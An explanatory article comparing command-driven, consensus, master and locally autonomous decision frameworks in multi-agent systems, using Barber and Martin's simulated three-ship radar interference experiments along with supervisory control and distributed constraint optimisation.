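# Levels of autonomy in human-machine systems: command-driven, consensus and locally autonomous designs compared

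## What does a level of autonomy measure?

A level of autonomy is a rank or category that describes how much a machine decides for itself about how to do its work. Engineers have proposed many sets of levels for aircraft, ships, weapons, robots and software. Some rank how work is divided between one person and one machine, and a well-known example has ten steps. Others cover groups of machines or people that work on connected problems, where some members may give orders to others. In the late 1990s, K. Suzanne Barber, Cheryl Martin and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin began developing an especially detailed classification for groups.

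The members of such a group are agents, which are programs, robots or people that pursue goals and can act on their surroundings. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, notes that the computer scientists Nicholas Jennings and Michael Wooldridge counted even a simple thermostat as an autonomous agent. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that share a setting, so each agent's actions can help or hinder the others.

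### Three ships and their radars

The Texas group tried out its ideas on a naval problem. When warships sail close together with radars on similar frequencies, one radar may pick up another's signal and be unable to tell it from its own echo, which makes real targets harder to detect. According to *Sensible Agents* (Barber, Goel and colleagues, 2000), a person using a rule-based program may need hours or days to find the best positions and frequencies for a typical group of ships. The situation at sea usually changes much faster than that. The group therefore gave the job to software agents, one for each ship, and tested them in simulation.

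Martin and Barber (2006), in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, used three ships at equal distances from a central point. A vessel from outside the group, such as a fishing boat, sat at that point. Its radar was half as strong as the ships' radars, and none of the agents could retune it. The simulator scored the interference one radar caused another on a linear scale. Two radars in the same place on the same frequency scored 100, and the score fell to 0 when they were far enough apart in distance, frequency or a combination of the two. In some runs a radar could disturb only ships level with it or to its north, so a ship could interfere with a neighbour's radar without any interference in return.

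Each agent's goal is to keep interference low by managing its own radar's frequency. A subgoal is a smaller task that serves a goal, for example "move the radar on ship 2 to a higher frequency". For Martin and Barber, making decisions about a goal means creating, selecting and allocating subgoals. Here, that means working out possible frequency changes, picking one, and assigning it to the ship that must carry it out. Decision authority is the right to make these decisions. It matters who holds it because a ship's own interest can conflict with the group's, as when a frequency that reduces interference on ship 1 may cause severe interference on ship 3.

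### Independence from people and independence from other agents

Many researchers in the 1990s who called a software agent autonomous meant that it worked without human intervention, oversight or control. Barber and Martin, in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, accept this meaning for a single program that serves a single user. It fits less well where many agents work together, because a human user may be far removed from what any particular agent does. Other researchers at the time meant freedom from control by any other agent, whether a person or a program. Barber and Martin make this wider meaning more exact by defining an agent's degree of autonomy with respect to a goal as the degree to which no other agent intervenes in deciding how to pursue that goal.

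Only some kinds of influence count as intervention under this definition. An order to move to a certain frequency reduces ship 1's autonomy, but ship 3 does not reduce it by changing its own frequency, which alters ship 1's surroundings, or by reporting its position, which alters what ship 1 believes. Martin and Barber's reason is that an agent still has to interpret the information it receives, while an agent that accepts assigned tasks is not free in the same way. They grant that influence over beliefs affects autonomy indirectly. This is a large concession, because a ship that receives a false position report will choose, without orders, a frequency it would not otherwise have chosen.

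The definition also applies to each goal separately. Barber and Martin use the thermostat to show why. People disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous, but they can easily agree that it keeps a room within a temperature range by itself and that it does not choose the temperature. The remaining dispute is over which of those goals matters more. Similarly, a ship's agent may have full control over its frequency and none over where the ship sails.

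A ship can be independent of people but not of other agents, or the reverse. Martin and Barber deliberately left people out of their simulations to exclude questions of safety, trust and unequal ability. Suppose the agent on ship 1 chooses all three frequencies and sends orders to the other two ships. Ship 2 then runs without human involvement but decides nothing about its own radar. If the ships instead have no contact with each other and a radar officer on ship 2 sets its frequency by hand, ship 2 is independent of the other ships' agents but wholly dependent on a person.

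A person is also an agent under the definition, so ship 2 has no autonomy in either case. For anyone concerned with human control of warships, however, the two cases are opposites. A level in the Texas classification measures how much of the decision authority over a goal an agent holds. It doesn't show whether a person or another machine holds the rest. This problem disappears only when the agent holds all of the authority.

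Even then, a person may be watching the agent. Barber and Martin dropped the word "oversight" from their definition because, they argued, any oversight that leads to action has to work through the agent's decisions. That is reasonable for an officer who overrules the agent, but less clearly so for one who follows every frequency change and could stop any of them but has so far had no reason to.

### Able to do the task, free to choose how

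Everyday talk about autonomous machines also confuses self-sufficiency with self-directedness. *Coactive Design*, a paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues on joint work between people and robots, separates the two. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without help. Self-directedness is freedom from outside constraints in doing it, which for a robot usually means freedom from human input. Both depend on the task and the circumstances. For example, a robot may be able to find its own way around, but only in an office building.

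Johnson and colleagues use the development of drones as an example of ability coming before freedom. Engineers first had to make the aircraft able to fly stably and follow a route. Once it could, the question became what its operators were willing to let it do on its own. A capable machine can still have very little freedom because its operators prefer to make the decisions.

In Martin and Barber's simulations, the level of autonomy measures an agent's freedom to decide. All the agents had the same abilities, and each could manage its radar unaided. An agent gave up some or all of its control only where another arrangement was expected to perform better. The simulator could also take away the ships' knowledge of each other's positions, so that every other ship appeared to be very far away. A ship that decided alone then kept all of its freedom, and so the same level of autonomy, but lost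 much of the information it needed to use that freedom well.

Measures that count human interventions are liable to confuse the two. Johnson and colleagues discuss one by the roboticist Holly Yanco, on which a remotely driven machine scores 100% intervention and a tour-guide robot 0%. They find the percentages between those extremes very subjective and point out the underlying assumption that people step in only when the robot cannot cope. An officer might also step in because the mission has changed or because regulations reserve the choice for a human, and a count of interventions would then make a capable agent look weak.

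### Supervisory control and the human in, on or out of the loop

Many systems use supervisory control, in which a person directs a computer that does the detailed work. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 US National Research Council workshop, gives a strict and a broad definition of the term. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop by measuring the state of the outside world, acting on it and using new measurements to correct its actions. In the broad sense, the computer need only condense raw data into a display, or turn a short command into detailed actions without checking the results. The person may be unable to tell which of these the computer is doing, because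 everything they see and do passes through it.

The name comes from a comparison with an office. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back with summaries. How closely the supervisor must be involved depends on how intelligent the staff are.

Sheridan and Hennessy list five tasks for the human supervisor: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the result. An officer in charge of the three ships might decide which frequency band the ships may use and enter it into the system. The officer would then watch the interference readings and make small adjustments, take over by hand if the agents went wrong, and choose a better band the next time. Monitoring and adjusting follow each other within moments, while the lessons reach the planning stage only after a long delay. The arrangement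 can also be very simple. In one of the report's examples, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

The division of work between person and computer varies across systems and across situations within one system. In the nuclear power plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronics triggered the main safety systems in an extreme emergency and the operators took the follow-up actions, but the operators had to manage less threatening failures by themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy conclude that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed because the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals, which means the person always retains some decision authority.

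A more popular vocabulary, most common in the debate over weapons, describes the person's position relative to the loop. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a weapon has a human in the loop if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. It has a human on the loop if it can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. The human is out of the loop if the weapon can do both without any human input or interaction, as Human Rights Watch (2013) put it in a review of US policy. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive instead grouped the last two categories under the term "autonomous weapon system", so a weapon that it classes as autonomous may still have an operator who can stop it.

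*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) restates the three phrases for automated processes in general. "In the loop" means that a human is directly involved, "on the loop" that a human oversees an otherwise automated process, and "out of the loop" that no human is involved at all. On the ships, having a human in the loop means that the radars change frequency only when an officer gives the command. With a human on the loop, the radars change frequency by themselves, but the officer can override them. With the human out of the loop, they change frequency without anyone taking part.

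These phrases describe only a system's independence from people. An officer on the loop may be supervising a fleet in which one ship's agent commands the rest, or one in which three agents vote on every change. The difference would matter to the officer, who would have one decision-maker to watch in the first fleet and three in the second.

### From dividing tasks to dividing authority

Early research on automation dealt with how to divide tasks between people and machines. Johnson and colleagues recount that human-factors researchers compared the general strengths and weaknesses of the two so that designers could assign each function to whichever performed it better. Supervisory control changed the person's job from doing part of the work to overseeing a machine that did it. Sheridan and Hennessy trace the comparison between this role and supervising human staff to a 1967 paper by William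 Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, and they say that operators had been taking on the role over the decade before their workshop. Much of the early work concerned machines in places that people could not easily reach. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) examined the remote control of underwater vehicles that searched for, recovered and handled objects on the seabed.

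In all of this work, a person had the highest authority. The software agents of the 1990s worked in groups and could take orders from a person or another program, so researchers had to ask how machines should divide authority among themselves. Barber (1999) proposed that agents should be able to choose their own place on a spectrum from taking orders, through joint planning, to deciding alone.

The spectrum contains three basic designs. A command-driven agent makes no decisions about how to pursue its goal and follows another's orders, as ships 2 and 3 do when ship 1 assigns all the frequencies. In true consensus, all the deciding agents have equal weight and must follow the joint decision, as when the three ships each propose a set of frequencies and then vote. A locally autonomous agent decides alone about its own goal and gives no orders, as when each ship tunes its own radar. An agent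 that decides alone and gives orders to at least one other is a master.

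## How are agents sorted into command-driven, consensus and locally autonomous?

Sorting agents under these labels requires a rule about which outside influences reduce an agent's autonomy. Barber and Martin (2001), in *Dynamic adaptive autonomy in multiagent systems*, observe that researchers often cite autonomy as a characteristic of agents but rarely agree about it. Their definition starts with freedom from control by any other agent, then corrects that idea in several steps.

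### Three ways to influence an agent

Autonomy requires more than freedom from control, because a radar that nobody has switched on is also free from control. Barber and Martin therefore add two properties that many other researchers considered necessary. An autonomous agent has goals, and it pursues them actively by considering them, deciding how to achieve them and acting on its decisions.

Even such an agent can't escape all interference. Barber and Martin, building on work by Cristiano Castelfranchi, distinguish three ways others can intervene. Others can change the agent's environment, influence its beliefs by giving it information, or help determine which goals and tasks it pursues. In the slides for a 2002 talk, they named the corresponding kinds of freedom environmental isolation, incredulity and self-determination.

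A single message can intervene in all three ways. When ship 1 orders ship 2 to a new frequency, the radio signal changes ship 2's surroundings, and ship 2 comes to believe that ship 1 wants it to move and acquires a new task. Barber and Martin classify each interaction by its main effect, so this order counts as determining a task. They admit that the main effect can be hard to identify from outside and may depend on how the agent works internally. For example, if ship 2's program always changes frequency when another ship announces a move to its frequency, ship 3 can use such an announcement to make ship 2 move as reliably as it could with an order, even though the message has the form of information.

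Barber and Martin treat freedom in choosing goals and tasks as the primary dimension of autonomy, partly because someone with authority, such as an employer or a military commander, can assign a task without convincing the subordinate that it needs doing. If ship 3 has no authority over ship 2, it can only supply information, and ship 2 may not draw the intended conclusion. Martin and Barber also wanted a setting that agents could adjust during operation, a "knob to turn", and agents can agree to transfer the right to assign tasks much more easily than they can agree on how far to believe one another.

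*Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, by Huber, proposed a rival measure that does take influence over beliefs into account. A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent is a program that stores its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to as separate structures. Huber scores the agent's autonomy separately for its beliefs, goals, intentions and capabilities. Each score is the number of layers of reasoning and representation between outside influences and the structure, counted along the shortest route. A score of zero would mean that outsiders had direct access to the structure and complete control over it. An infinite score would mean that they could not affect it at all, which Huber thinks would probably indicate a "completely sociopathic agent".

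One of Huber's aims was to separate gullible agents from those that check what they hear. A ship that copies every position report straight into its map would have a lower belief score than one that first compares the report with its own sensors. The Texas labels don't capture this difference, although it determines which ship a false report will mislead. However, Huber counts a layer because it gives the agent an opportunity to reject information, even if the agent never uses it. His scores also depend on how a program is built, so an agent has to add or remove layers to change them, but ship 2 can hand its frequency decisions to ship 1 and take them back later without changing its program. The Texas group's narrower definition suits its purpose of rearranging authority among agents, but it is a poor guide to how easily others can deceive them.

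### One agent at several levels

Barber and Martin treat autonomy as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property, since intervention can be stronger or weaker. A ship with one vote among three, for example, has partial control over a decision. They also assess the degree of autonomy separately for each goal, as in their thermostat example.

The thermostat can even have two levels of autonomy within what looks like one job. It is command-driven with respect to the wider goal of keeping a room comfortable, because the occupant decides that this means 20 degrees and the thermostat has to comply. But it decides alone when to turn the heating on and off, so it is locally autonomous for the narrower goal of holding the room at 20 degrees. The same is true of most agents that take orders, because orders rarely specify every detail of how to carry them out. Calling an agent "command-driven"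 therefore conveys little unless one also names the goal.

### Who decides, about which goals, and who must comply

Martin and Barber write each decision-making framework as a triple, (D, G, C). D is the set of agents that make the decisions, G is the set of goals they make decisions about, and C is the set of agents that must carry out the decisions. The agents in C have committed in advance to accept the resulting tasks, and an agent that refuses a task incurs a penalty. An agent can belong to D, C or both.

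Every goal in G belongs to a particular agent, even when several agents want the same thing. In Martin and Barber's example, a robot has to get through a maze, and a second agent can manipulate the maze. Both agents may intend that the robot gets through. These are two goals with the same content, and G contains both if the agents work together. In earlier theories of joint intention, the group held a single shared commitment, which could not survive intact once the members were unable to cooperate. With separate goals, each agent can carry on in its own way if communication fails. The ships need this because a ship that loses radio contact with the others must still deal with interference.

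If G contains several goals, the decision-makers must find a solution that satisfies all of them at once. One framework can cover many goals, and one agent can take part in many frameworks, but each goal can have only one framework at a time. The triple does not specify how the decision-makers decide, so a group that votes and a group that negotiates can have the same triple.

The triple determines the labels. In Martin and Barber's conditions, |D| is the number of agents in D, and likewise for the other sets.

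| Label | Deciding agents (D) | Goals (G) | Agents that must comply (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-driven | The agent is not in D | No condition | The agent is in C |
| True consensus | \|D\| > 1, the agent is in D, and all members have equal power | No condition | \|C\| = \|D\|, and every member of D is in C |
| Locally autonomous | \|D\| = 1, and the agent is in D | \|G\| = 1, and the goal is the agent's own | \|C\| = 1, and the agent is in C |
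| Master | \|D\| = 1, and the agent is in D | No condition | At least one other agent is in C |

For the three ships, let g1 be ship 1's goal of keeping interference low, and let g2 and g3 be the matching goals of ships 2 and 3. Four of the arrangements that Martin and Barber studied then look like this:

| Arrangement | Triples (D, G, C) |
|---|---|
| Every ship locally autonomous | ({1}, {g1}, {1}) and ({2}, {g2}, {2}) and ({3}, {g3}, {3}) |
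| Ship 1 as master of both others | ({1}, {g1, g2, g3}, {1, 2, 3}) |
| All three in consensus | ({1, 2, 3}, {g1, g2, g3}, {1, 2, 3}) |
| Ship 1 as master of ship 2, ship 3 alone | ({1}, {g1, g2}, {1, 2}) and ({3}, {g3}, {3}) |

When ship 1 is master, it appears in C because it also assigns a frequency to its own radar. The full master and full consensus arrangements differ only in D, because they cover the same goals and the same three ships must comply. In the mixed arrangement, ship 1 must find frequencies that suit itself and ship 2, but under the framework it does not have to protect ship 3. In a fifth arrangement, two ships decide by consensus and the third decides alone. Martin and Barber chose these five arrangements from a larger set to cover the cases that interested them.

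### Arrangements without a label

Some of the possibilities outside those five do not fit any label. Suppose ships 1 and 2 decide together, with equal weight, for all three ships. The triple is ({1, 2}, {g1, g2, g3}, {1, 2, 3}). Ship 3 is command-driven, but ships 1 and 2, which hold all the power in the group, have no label. They are not in true consensus, because C contains an agent that has no part in the decision, and neither is a master, because a master decides alone. This arrangement is common among people, as when a board of directors makes joint decisions that its staff must carry out.

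A smaller gap affects agents that work entirely alone. Suppose ship 1 also had the goal of saving power, and chose its frequency and signal strength together because each affected the other. It would be the only agent in D and in C, but it would fail the condition for local autonomy because G would contain two goals. It would not be a master either, because it would have no followers. Martin and Barber explicitly allow agents to combine goals, so this looks like an oversight. The condition could be changed to allow any number of the agent's own goals.

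A more serious difficulty is that the 2006 conditions consider who owns a goal only for local autonomy. McKay and Barber (1998) wrote earlier, in *Goal and Responsibility Allocation in Sensible Agent-Based Systems*, that the labels differ mainly in the relationship between the agent that owns a goal and the agent that plans for it. A locally autonomous agent does both, while a command-driven agent owns a goal but has given the planning to a master. Under the 2006 conditions, ship 2 is command-driven whether it has handed its own goal to ship 1 or merely carries out tasks for one of ship 1's goals. In the first case it has given up control over its own interests, but in the second it may still decide alone about its own goal.

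That second situation can cause problems. Suppose ship 1 commands ship 2 for g1, with the triple ({1}, {g1}, {1, 2}), while ship 2 keeps ({2}, {g2}, {2}) for itself. Martin and Barber say that two frameworks conflict only if they apply to the same goal, so these two can coexist. But ship 2 has one radar, and ship 1 may order it to a frequency that ship 2's own plan rules out. Ship 2 then counts as locally autonomous for g2 even though ship 1 controls its only means of achieving g2. The label does not show such clashes. The Texas agents had a separate component for them, which Barber and colleagues call the Conflict Resolution Advisor.

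In all these cases, the triple describes the arrangement correctly but the labels do not. Martin and Barber introduced the labels because sets of agents and goals are harder to talk about. The labels work well as shorthand for the five arrangements in the experiments, but a designer with a different arrangement should write out the triple.

### Is consensus halfway?

Barber and Martin's slides place the labels on a scale from 0 to 1. Command-driven is at 0, locally autonomous and master are both at 1, and true consensus is in between. This order is right for an agent's control over a single goal, because a member of a consensus group has more say than a follower and less than an agent that decides alone.

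The distances between the levels are less certain. If equal weight means an equal share of control, each member has half the control over a goal in a group of two, a third in a group of three and a tenth in a group of ten. Consensus would then be a midpoint only for pairs, and in a large group it would lie close to command-driven. This calculation also assumes that control divides neatly into shares, but an agent in a group that must agree unanimously can block any decision, which gives it more influence than a one-tenth share suggests.

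The line also leaves out what an agent gains by joining a group. Assuming equal shares again, a ship that moves from local autonomy to three-way consensus gives up two-thirds of the control over its own goal and gains a third of the control over each of the other two ships' goals, so its total control is unchanged. A ship that becomes command-driven loses all control over its own goal and gains none over any other ship's. Consensus therefore fits poorly as a midpoint between local autonomy and being command-driven.

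Master and locally autonomous agents share the same end of the line because the definition of autonomy depends only on whether others intervene in an agent's decisions, and nobody intervenes in either case. But they affect the rest of the group very differently. If three locally autonomous ships accept ship 1 as master, ships 2 and 3 drop from 1 to 0 on the line, while ship 1 stays at 1 even though it now controls the whole group. A proper description of ship 1 therefore needs to cover at least how far it controls its own decisions and which other agents it commands.

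### From four values to three sets

*Supporting Dynamic Adaptive Autonomy for Agent-based Systems*, a 1996 workshop paper on manufacturing, used "level of autonomy" to mean the type of interactions an agent has with the other agents in its system. It argued that designers can fix one level in advance if they can predict the problems an agent will face, but that in changing conditions the right level may depend on the situation.

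Two years later, McKay and Barber described a level by four values: responsibility, commitment, independence and authority. Each agent attached a set of these values to every goal for which it had some responsibility. They listed command-driven, consensus, locally autonomous and master as four typical levels, but by 2000 the group was drawing the spectrum with locally autonomous and master at the same point. Barber and Martin (2001) still used four components but called them planning-responsibility, authority-over, commitment and independence. They applied them to an agent's role in solving a problem and treated its level of autonomy as a consequence of that role.

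The triple was in place by the 2002 talk, and the 2006 article set out the conditions for each label. Planning-responsibility corresponds roughly to membership of D, and authority-over to the list of agents in C. Commitment was kept outside the triple, as the penalty for breaking an agreement, while independence has no set of its own. The older values described one agent in relation to one of its goals, whereas a triple describes the whole group that makes and carries out a decision, and each member's label can be read from it.

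This version is simpler partly because it leaves out differences in power among the decision-makers. Martin and Barber note that their fuller earlier representation allowed some to have more strength than others, which allowed for supervising and supervised roles. In the 2006 experiments, every agent in D played an equal part. Suppose instead that ship 1 had two votes and the other two ships had one each. Ship 1 would have more influence than a member of a true consensus but could not carry a majority alone, and none of the labels describes that position. With three votes, ship 1 would win every majority vote and would effectively be a master. But D would still list all three ships, and because Martin and Barber treat the equal-power condition as met whenever D records no differences in strength, their test would classify this group as a true consensus.

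## How does each design reach a decision, and which performs best?

The triple (D, G, C) records who decides but not how, so Martin and Barber had to write a decision procedure for each design before they could compare the designs. The procedures differ in how long they take, how many messages they need and how much each ship has to know about the others.

The simulation runs in processing phases, and in each phase an agent can try once to find a better way of meeting its goal. Between phases, the agents' actions take effect, the simulator updates the surroundings, and the agents read their sensors again. With a three-phase procedure, the ships may therefore carry out a plan that one of them drew up two sensor readings ago.

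### A ship that decides alone

A locally autonomous ship picks a frequency for its own radar and switches to it in a single phase. Because switching takes more effort than staying put, the ship has a one-in-four chance in each phase of keeping its current frequency, even if it is experiencing interference. Otherwise it looks for a frequency that reduces interference across the whole group. If a frequency would raise total interference by no more than 15%, the ship still has a one-in-two chance of adopting it.

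This last rule helps the ships escape from a local minimum, a set of frequencies that no ship can improve by changing only its own frequency, even though a better set exists. For example, ships 1 and 2 may both have to move to new frequencies before ship 3 has enough room. If ships accepted only improvements, ships 1 and 2 might never move.

In this simulation, a ship that decides alone still tries to reduce the total radar interference for the group. This matters most in the runs where radars disturbed no ship to their south, because a selfish ship at the southern edge would have had no reason to move. Martin and Barber's results for local autonomy therefore come from cooperative ships, and ships with competing interests might do much worse.

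### A master and its followers

When one ship is master, only that ship looks for solutions. In every phase it searches for better frequencies for all the radars it controls, unless all of them are already free of interference. It retunes its own radar immediately and sends orders to its followers, which receive them and retune in the next phase. The decision therefore takes two phases, and between them the master is on its new frequency while its followers are still on their old ones.

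A master accepts a solution only if it lowers the total. Martin and Barber left out the rule for escaping from local minima because this design has more central control. A master can change the frequencies of several radars at once, so no radar has to change first, but its search can still settle on a mediocre set of frequencies.

Barber and colleagues described an earlier version of the search in 2000. The master first chose its own frequency without regard to its followers. It then chose a frequency for each follower in turn, keeping its earlier choices fixed, and started again if it could not find one for every follower.

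This design needs a working link from the master to each follower, and the master must hold accurate information about the whole group. If its memory wrongly places ship 3 far away, the master may give ship 3 a frequency that clashes with ship 2's, and both ships will obey. In the 2000 version, a follower could report back if it still suffered interference after retuning, but in the 2006 procedure followers only wait for orders.

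### A group that votes

In the first phase of true consensus, every ship finds a set of frequencies for the whole group, as a master would. It sends this proposal to the other ships, along with an update on its own radar, including its position. In the second phase, each ship uses these updates to correct its picture of the group, compares the proposals, and votes for the one it expects to cause the least total interference. It can also vote for no change. In the third phase, the ships count the votes, break any tie by a fixed rule, and retune according to the winning proposal.

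Three ships can propose three different plans, and ships with different information check them. But the ships have more information when they vote than when they propose, because the position updates arrive with the proposals. If all three start with badly wrong positions, they will choose the best of three poor plans, and the corrections can't improve the plans until the next round of proposals.

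Consensus requires more communication than command. In a group of n ships, a master sends n − 1 orders. In consensus, each ship sends a proposal and a vote to each of the others, so one decision takes 2n(n − 1) messages.

| Design | Phases per decision | Messages, 3 ships | Messages, 8 ships | If the radio fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All locally autonomous | 1 | 0 | 0 | Every ship can still retune |
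| One master | 2 | 2 | 7 | Only the master can retune |
| All in consensus | At least 3 | 12 | 112 | The group cannot decide |

These counts leave out the position updates, which would add 6 messages for three ships and 56 for eight. They are also based on each message having a single recipient. If every ship could hear every transmission, eight ships could reach a consensus with 16 transmissions, while a master could send all its orders in one.

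Ships can also reach consensus without a vote. In the 2000 version, each ship attached to its proposal an estimate of the interference that would result, and all the ships adopted the proposal with the lowest estimate. This halves the count to n(n − 1), but it favours ships that underestimate interference. A ship whose data wrongly place the others far away will estimate almost no interference from any plan, so its proposal will tend to win. Under the 2006 procedure, the other ships evaluate that proposal using their own information and can vote it down.

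### The 72 situations

Martin and Barber tested five arrangements: the three pure designs and the two mixtures of a pair with a ship that decides alone. They varied four features of the situation:

- The radio worked either between all the ships or between none of them.
- The ships could sense one another's positions either perfectly or not at all.
- Interference either ran in every direction or never reached ships further south.
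- The ships lay at one of nine distances from the central point. At distance 0 they were all in the same place, and at 58, the greatest distance, no choice of frequencies could cause interference.

These features combine to give 2 × 2 × 2 × 9 = 72 situations, which with five arrangements makes 360 cases. Martin and Barber ran each case 200 times with different starting frequencies, for 72,000 runs in all. They measured the average interference that the ships' radars suffered over the whole run, including the time before the ships found a solution, so a slow procedure scored worse than a fast one that arrived at the same frequencies.

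Every arrangement did well when a run began with little interference, and the starting frequencies could affect the result more than the choice of arrangement did. To correct for this, Martin and Barber compared each result with the average for all five arrangements from the same start. The relative score is (p − q)/q, where p is the interference under one arrangement and q is that average. An arrangement with interference of 15 where the average was 20 would score −0.25, a quarter below average. They then averaged these scores over the 200 runs to find the best arrangement in each situation.

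They repeated the experiment with four to eight agents. The table gives the share of situations in which each arrangement performed best with four agents and with eight.

| Best arrangement | 3 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|
| All locally autonomous | 44% | 31% |
| One master, all others command-driven | 4% | 6% |
| All in consensus | 13% | 21% |
| Master with follower(s), plus local autonomy | 13% | 3% |
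| Consensus, plus local autonomy (3 agents) or a master with follower(s) (8 agents) | 0% | 4% |
| No clear winner | 26% | 36% |

For three agents, the percentages correspond to 32, 3, 9, 9, 0 and 19 of the 72 situations. Most differences between arrangements were statistically significant, so chance is unlikely to explain why the best arrangement changed from one situation to another.

The only significant trend Martin and Barber found was a small rise in the share for full consensus, from 13% with three agents to 21% with six or more. The share for local autonomy falls between the two columns, but this is not a trend, because it was 47% with seven agents. They judged that the situation mattered more than the number of agents.

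### What the shares depend on

Local autonomy performed best in more situations than any other arrangement, but the radio was down in 36 of the 72 situations. Without radio, a master's orders never arrive, and a consensus group is stuck because each ship waits for all the proposals before it votes. Ships that decide alone can all carry on, so local autonomy had a large advantage in those situations. Martin and Barber contrast the success of local autonomy without communication with that of consensus when communication was available.

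The procedure for full consensus suggests that all nine of its wins came from the 36 situations with a working radio. If so, it won a quarter of those. The 44% figure would be of little use to a fleet whose radios almost always worked.

Other choices in the set-up affected the shares. At the greatest distance there is no interference to remove, so all five arrangements must tie, which accounts for eight of the 19 situations without a winner. Two of the nine distances were 9 and 10, so the table counts some nearly identical situations twice. Martin and Barber chose the distances to cover a range of difficulty, and the shares don't account for how often real ships would meet each distance. They also don't show by how much an arrangement won, but Martin's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for multi-agent systems* (2001), contains the absolute differences.

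A harder problem is that the procedures differed in more than who made the decisions. Only the locally autonomous ships had the rule for escaping from local minima, and only the consensus ships exchanged positions. When position sensing failed but the radio worked, a consensus group could recover the missing positions and a master could not, although requesting them would have taken only two short messages per follower. Where consensus beat a master, the reason may have been shared information rather than shared authority, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

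The measure also covered only interference, so sending messages carried no penalty. Consensus took the same minimum of three phases with eight agents as with three, although the number of proposals and votes rose from 12 to 112. On a slow or crowded channel, consensus's gains in larger groups might disappear. Barber and Martin's slides listed two other possible measures, the time to reach a solution and the average number of solutions attempted. Local autonomy could do well on time but badly on the number of attempts, since its attempts are quick but poorly coordinated.

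Martin and Barber warn that the results do not carry over directly to systems with other situations or procedures, and they do not present the shares as a guide to choosing a design. A poor method of negotiation, for example, could make every arrangement with more than one decision-maker perform badly. They conclude that in at least one system the best arrangement depends on the situation, and they then tested whether ships could gain by switching between arrangements.

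### No one best way to organise

Contingency theory is a similar conclusion about human organisations. Martin and Barber credit its first formal statement to Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch's 1967 book *Organization and Environment*. In their summary, there is no one best way to organise, some ways are more effective than others, and the best way depends on conditions in the organisation's environment.

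The radar results fit the first and third claims. Although local autonomy is the fastest design and needs no radio, other arrangements won 21 of the situations with three agents, so coordination was sometimes worth the delay. Support for the second claim is more mixed. Besides the eight situations that had to end in a tie, another 11 had no clear winner, and in those the choice of arrangement may have made little difference.

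Contingency theory is of little practical help to designers unless they know which conditions matter. Martin and Barber collected several findings on this from earlier research. Decentralised control worked well when agents shared few resources, and central control when they shared many. Central systems were faster and more accurate on simple tasks, and distributed systems on complex ones. Decentralised decision-makers could respond better to uncertainty and outside changes, but a central one saved the time they spent negotiating.

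These findings are hard to apply to the ships. Their limited range of shared frequencies favours having a master, but a master may work less well if the ships are unsure of one another's positions. Martin and Barber also cite research in which decentralised control reduced communication, because agents exchanged partial solutions instead of sending raw data to a central site. In their own simulation, consensus needed far more messages than a master did, mainly because the simulated master collects no data from its followers before it decides. A real master might have to, and the difference in the number of messages would then be smaller.

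### Central and distributed methods elsewhere

Computer scientists have studied the same trade-off in distributed constraint optimisation. *Analyzing the Performance of Distributed Algorithms* (Lass, Sultanik and Regli) defines this as a problem in which a group of agents must choose values for variables to minimise or maximise the total cost of the constraints. The radar problem takes this form if each ship's frequency is a variable and the interference between two radars is a cost. A common test problem is graph colouring, in which as few neighbouring points as possible should share a colour, much as neighbouring ships should avoid sharing a frequency.

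Adopt and OptAPO, two methods that researchers often compare, differ in how far they centralise the problem. Adopt, which Modi, Shen and colleagues (2005) presented in *ADOPT*, keeps the problem spread among the agents, which make local decisions from cautious estimates of cost without waiting for certainty about the whole problem. In OptAPO, which Roger Mailler and Victor Lesser introduced in *Solving Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems Using Cooperative Mediation*, some agents act as mediators. Each mediator is rather like a master for one part of the problem, gathering that part in one place and recommending a solution to the other agents involved.

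Early comparisons counted cycles, the rounds in which agents compute and exchange messages, and OptAPO needed fewer of them than Adopt. Davin and Modi, in *Impact of Problem Centralization in Distributed Constraint Optimization Algorithms*, objected that a count of cycles ignores the computation within each one, which can be much heavier for an agent that has gathered a large part of the problem. They proposed a measure called cycle-based runtime, which in simplified notation is:

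runtime = L × m + t × c

Here m is the number of cycles, L is the communication delay in each cycle, and t is the time needed to check one constraint. The number of checks, c, includes only those made by the busiest agent in each cycle, because the others work at the same time.

The delay can change which method is faster. Suppose that a distributed method takes 100 cycles with 10 checks in each, and a more centralised one takes 10 cycles with 1,000 checks in each. If each check takes a thousandth of a second and each cycle adds a delay of L seconds, the distributed method takes 100L + 1 seconds and the centralised one takes 10L + 10. The distributed method is therefore faster only when the delay is less than a tenth of a second. Using their measure, Davin and Modi found that Adopt beat OptAPO over a range of delays, even though OptAPO took fewer cycles.

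In this example, slow communication favours the centralised method because it needs fewer exchanges. A complete loss of communication works against it, because no agent can gather information from the others or send them a solution. The radar experiment tested only perfect communication and no communication, so it could not show what happens in between.

Cycle-based runtime can predict how one method's running time will grow, but it can rank two methods only if L and t have been measured for each. Lass and colleagues ran Adopt and another distributed method, DPOP, on five tablet computers connected by a wired network. Each method's actual running time generally rose in proportion to its cycle-based runtime. But L and t, which were supposed to be constants, differed between methods and between problems even though the network stayed the same. On graph colouring, their value for t was about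 61 for Adopt and 1,986 for DPOP. Lass and colleagues did not test OptAPO, but their finding casts doubt on any ranking of Adopt and OptAPO that uses the same constants for both.

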